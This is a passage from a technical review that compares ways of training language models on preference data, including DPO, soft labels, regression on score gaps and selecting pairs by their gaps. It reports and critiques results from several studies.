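| DPO, all pairs | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO, loosest filter | 6.93 (94%) | 6.76 (83%) |
| DPO, middle filter | 7.03 (58%) | 7.04 (74%) |
| DPO, strictest filter | 7.07 (35%) | 7.08 (57%) |
| Soft labels, all pairs | 7.53 | 7.23 |

On SHP, DPO made the model worse and soft labels made it better. The strictest filter closed 0.59 points of the 0.74-point difference between the two methods without using the score gaps in the loss. Most of the gain on SHP came from no longer treating near-ties as certain wins.

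The UltraFeedback column is harder to trust. Removing only the ties, 6% of the pairs, lowered DPO's score by 0.47 points, and removing a further 59% of the data recovered part of that loss. These differences look like variation between runs, and they are larger than the 0.13 points by which soft labels beat DPO. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the two methods scored 6.10 and 6.09.

The soft-label model's preferences were better calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average distance between predicted win probabilities and actual win rates, was 0.097 on a set of earlier human comparisons, compared with 0.198 for DPO. In the third epoch, DPO's implicit-reward gaps rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while the soft-label model's gaps stayed moderate and its score rose. A finite target for the reward gap explains this difference, but any finite target might work as well. The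 best evidence in the paper that targets specific to each pair matter is that uniform label smoothing, which also has a finite target, scored only 7.12.

### Sign against size

Whitfill and Slocum ran the most direct test of how much the size of the score gap adds to training. They used a reward model to score both responses in pairs from UltraFeedback. They then gave DPO only the sign of the gap between the two scores, and gave CDPO the size of the gap as a regression target.

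The rest of the training was the same for both. Whitfill and Slocum started from a Mistral-7B model already fine-tuned on chat data and followed the Zephyr recipe with $\beta=0.1$. They updated a small set of added weights for one epoch, in batches of four pairs. They then had each model answer 1,000 held-out prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for the answers.

CDPO, which trains on the sizes of score gaps, raised average reward above the starting model's by 50% more than training on only the signs of the gaps. It had gained more reward after 2,000 steps (8,000 pairs) than the sign-trained model had after more than 14,000 steps (at least 56,000 pairs). On 1,000 validation pairs, the two models ranked responses about equally well when the score gap was narrow, but CDPO did better at medium gaps and better still at wide ones, which the method emphasizes in training.

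A Skywork reward model that Whitfill and Slocum had fine-tuned on their payment data supplied both the labels and the evaluation. Using the same model for both helps test whether the policy learns anything from the size of a gap, because the evaluation uses exactly the quantity that the hard labels discarded. The evaluation can't show that people would prefer the answers, or what would have happened if the scores had been wrong.

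The comparison also changed the loss along with the targets. It replaced DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, which behaves differently even when every target is the same. Regressing on a constant target, as IPO does, would have measured the effect of the loss alone, as would keeping every sign and shuffling the sizes of the score gaps among the pairs. The paper reports neither control. It also gives no KL divergences for this experiment, so some of the extra reward may come from moving further from the reference policy, which DPO could also have done with a smaller $\beta$. A sevenfold reduction in data is a large effect, though, and I would not expect those controls to remove all of it.

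The gains were smaller and less consistent when the targets were human payments. Five labelers gave the amounts, which took roughly 6% to 10% longer than picking a winner. On held-out pairs, DPO ranked the preferred response higher 51.1% of the time and CDPO 51.6%, so neither did much better than guessing. When each pair was weighted by its payment, DPO scored 52.8% and CDPO 56.7%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style (66.7% to 55.6%), while CDPO did slightly better on pairs that differed in substance. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model and DPO won 3.8%.

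These results varied widely with $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly. CDPO scored higher than DPO on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings, which supports the claim about priorities, but with so much variation, any single figure is a poor estimate.

### The same scores with fresh responses

The 2024 methods mostly trained on a fixed set of responses. In later work, the current policy writes new responses each round, which are scored and used for further training. REBEL was built for this, but Kim, Yun and colleagues point out that its score gaps compound, because it measures the implicit reward against the previous round's policy and so adds the full gap again each round. In the running example with $\beta=1$, five rounds would widen the gaps of 1 and 2 to 5 and 10, and the policy would write A 99.3%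 of the time instead of 70.5%. This raises the average score but loses the scale that the regression was supposed to preserve.

One proposed repair measures the implicit reward against the original reference policy in every round. The other keeps the latest policy as the reference but subtracts the reward learned in earlier rounds from the target.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM scoring all responses, and compared the methods by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model had 32.0%:

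| Training | Fixed responses | New responses each round |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| Soft labels | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 43.8%, falling to 42.9% |
| Regression with reduced targets | – | 44.1% |

DPO and the soft-label methods ran for three rounds or epochs, and the regression methods ran for five. REBEL peaked in its third round, as expected from the compounding argument, but its later decline was small.

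After the length adjustment, DPO with hard labels did best on both fixed and new responses. Without the adjustment, soft labels led DPO on new responses by 44.1% to 43.5%, so the two are best described as nearly tied there. On fixed responses, DPO led by nearly five points. Using new responses instead of fixed ones raised DPO's score by about four points, more than any gap-aware loss did in this experiment.

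This is hard to reconcile with the 50% advantage that Whitfill and Slocum found. Different evaluations may explain part of the discrepancy. AlpacaEval counts how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers an answer, so a large improvement on one prompt counts no more than a small one, whereas an average reward gives the large improvement more weight. ArmoRM's scores are also not log-odds, and a single multiplier may have scaled them badly. If the multiplier was too small, the soft labels would have trained the model to change only slightly, which would fit the weak result on fixed responses.

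Kim, Yun and colleagues also argue theoretically for using the scores directly. When a developer samples each label from a Bradley–Terry probability, the error in the learned rewards shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of pairs. Score gaps don't have this sampling noise, and under the paper's assumptions the error shrinks like $1/n$ until it reaches the reward model's own error. But the usual pipeline doesn't sample its hard labels, so they have no sampling noise either.

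### Reading a judge's whole verdict

An AI judge that gives a numerical rating usually assigns some probability to several numbers, but most pipelines keep only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely ratings are equal, so the pair is a tie, but the mean ratings are 7.4 and 6.6, a gap of 0.8. If we independently draw one rating for each response, the first is higher 64% of the time and never lower. Counting ties as half a win gives a soft label of 0.82 without choosing $\gamma$.

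Wang, Zhang and Choi tested four judges on two benchmarks of human preferences and found that the mean verdict was more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges rated responses one at a time without first writing out their reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Much of the gain from using a judge's mean rating instead of its most likely rating comes from ties. On a scale of 1 to 9, the most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean rating favored the right response 72% and 69% of the time, respectively. The judges' rating distributions therefore contained a preference on many of the pairs that a pipeline would have dropped or labelled at random.

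Having the judge reason before its verdict removed much of this information. It cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from 0.103 to 0.039, because the reasoning had already settled on one number by the time it ended. Averaged over the judges, dropping the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean rating by 6.5 points and that of the most likely rating by 1.4. But smaller judges did much worse without reasoning when they had to name the better of two responses. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model made for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

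These experiments measure how well judges rate responses, but not how the ratings affect training. A more accurate mean rating gives better labels even if the pipeline then records only which response scored higher, so the gain doesn't depend on a loss that uses the score gap. The spread of a judge's ratings reflects the judge's own uncertainty rather than the spread of human opinion, so developers who turn it into soft labels still need to check it against human choices.

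### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Regression and Bradley–Terry training normally use different data, which makes them hard to compare. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) removed that difference for reward models by adding human preferences to the HelpSteer2 dataset, which already had human ratings of each response. The new preferences compare the same responses, and each is labeled with its strength.

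On RewardBench, the best version of each approach did about equally well. Among the Bradley–Terry versions, multiplying each pair's loss by the stated preference strength worked better than subtracting the strength as a margin. Training a model first on the ratings and then on the weighted preferences worked best.

The responses were the same throughout, so better responses can't explain these differences. Some of the combined version's advantage comes from more data, since it was trained on two sets of human judgments. Weighting has no finite optimum, as the loss table shows. It improved the ranking, which is what RewardBench tests, but didn't give the learned gaps the right size.

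### Choosing pairs by their gaps

A developer can also keep the loss unchanged and use the scores to choose the pairs. When the score gap is wide, the higher-scoring response is more likely to be better. But in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave worse results as they sampled more responses per prompt. Results were better, and kept improving with more samples, when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean.

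The lowest-scoring of several hundred responses is often garbled or off topic, so learning to avoid it teaches a policy little about the answers it normally writes. This explanation is plausible, but I know of no test that isolates it. It is consistent with Pukdee and colleagues' advice to sample fewer candidates per prompt when labels are cheap. In both cases, the scores help select better pairs, but the policy is not trained on their scale.

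*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) also uses scores to choose training pairs. For each of 450 mathematics problems, a model wrote eight solutions using different strategies, such as working backwards or verifying each step. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judge scored each solution between 0 and 1. The first round of training paired the best solution with each of the other seven. The second round paired solutions that used the same strategy, usually a repaired version with the original, and drew on narrow, medium and wide score gaps in fixed proportions. The paper describes its training as utility-weighted, but the loss in both rounds was ordinary DPO.

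One paper argues that DPO recovers the judge's scores, because at the optimum the implicit-reward gap equals the score gap. This would follow if the labels were sampled from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1, and under that model the lower-scoring solution would win at least 27% of the time. In the paper's data it never wins. The paper reports that implicit rewards rose almost linearly with the judge's scores after training, but nothing in the loss stops the implicit-reward gaps from growing larger than the score gaps.

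Their claim about sample efficiency has a similar flaw. They state that ranking $K$ solutions to a problem takes on the order of $K^2\log K$ binary comparisons, but only $K$ scores. Yet their comparisons are noise-free, so comparing every pair once is enough to reveal the whole ranking. That takes $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, or 28 for eight solutions.

The method still worked. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 69.8% of the DeepMath test problems, up from 64.2%, and scored 79.2% on the HumanEval coding test, compared with 76.1% for DPO on binary labels. In a scaling test on held-out comparisons, DPO with binary labels was slightly ahead when both methods used a quarter of the data (46.8% to 45.6%), but behind when both used all of it (56.4% to 58.9%). Mohsin and colleagues attribute this reversal to the richer information in continuous scores. The repaired solutions, which are new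 text that took up to five extra rounds of generation, could explain it equally well, and so could the separation of strategy from execution. Because the loss does not use the score gaps, the gain must come from better pairs and more data.

### When the scores are wrong

The gap-aware losses respond differently to a bad score. Suppose the true gap between B and C is 2, but a fault in the reward model makes it 50. A hard label is unaffected because B still wins. With regression, the gradient on this pair at the start of training is 25 times as large as it should be. With a soft label, the initial gradient only rises from 0.38 to 0.50, but the target probability is now almost 1, which the model can't reach in practice, so the soft label acts as a hard label.

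Keeping the score gap limits the harm from small errors in the proxy's scores. If A is 0.1 better than B but the proxy scores it 0.1 worse, a hard label pushes the policy towards B for as long as training lasts. With a soft label of 0.525 for B, or a regression target of 0.1, the push stops almost at once. Neither loss protects against a consistent bias in the proxy, which the policy learns as if it were quality.

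Fisch and colleagues tested regression on deliberately biased data. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel every pair. They then built training sets of 30,000 relabeled pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across the sets. For each set, they trained a new reward model on the biased labels, trained a policy to match that model's score gaps, and scored the results with the oracle.

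Matching the gaps beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, and again when it won more than 60% of the time. The reward model was trained on the same hard labels as DPO and started from the same small PaLM 2 model, so its gaps contained no information that the labels lacked. The benefit must come from how it pooled the labels and from giving the policy finite targets.

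Another experiment used five reward models at once, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. The policy was trained to match whichever model it currently fitted best, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. When short summaries won most often in the training data, this method did best of all, and the policy usually matched a model with the opposite bias to the data. To build the subsets, someone has to suspect the right bias beforehand.

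Most of the advantage disappeared on Anthropic's helpfulness data, to which Fisch and colleagues added no bias. A Gemini judge preferred the policy trained on one reward model's score gaps and the DPO policy equally often, in 48.2% of comparisons each. With five reward models, the judge preferred the policy trained on the gaps in 49.7% of comparisons and the DPO policy in 46.9%.
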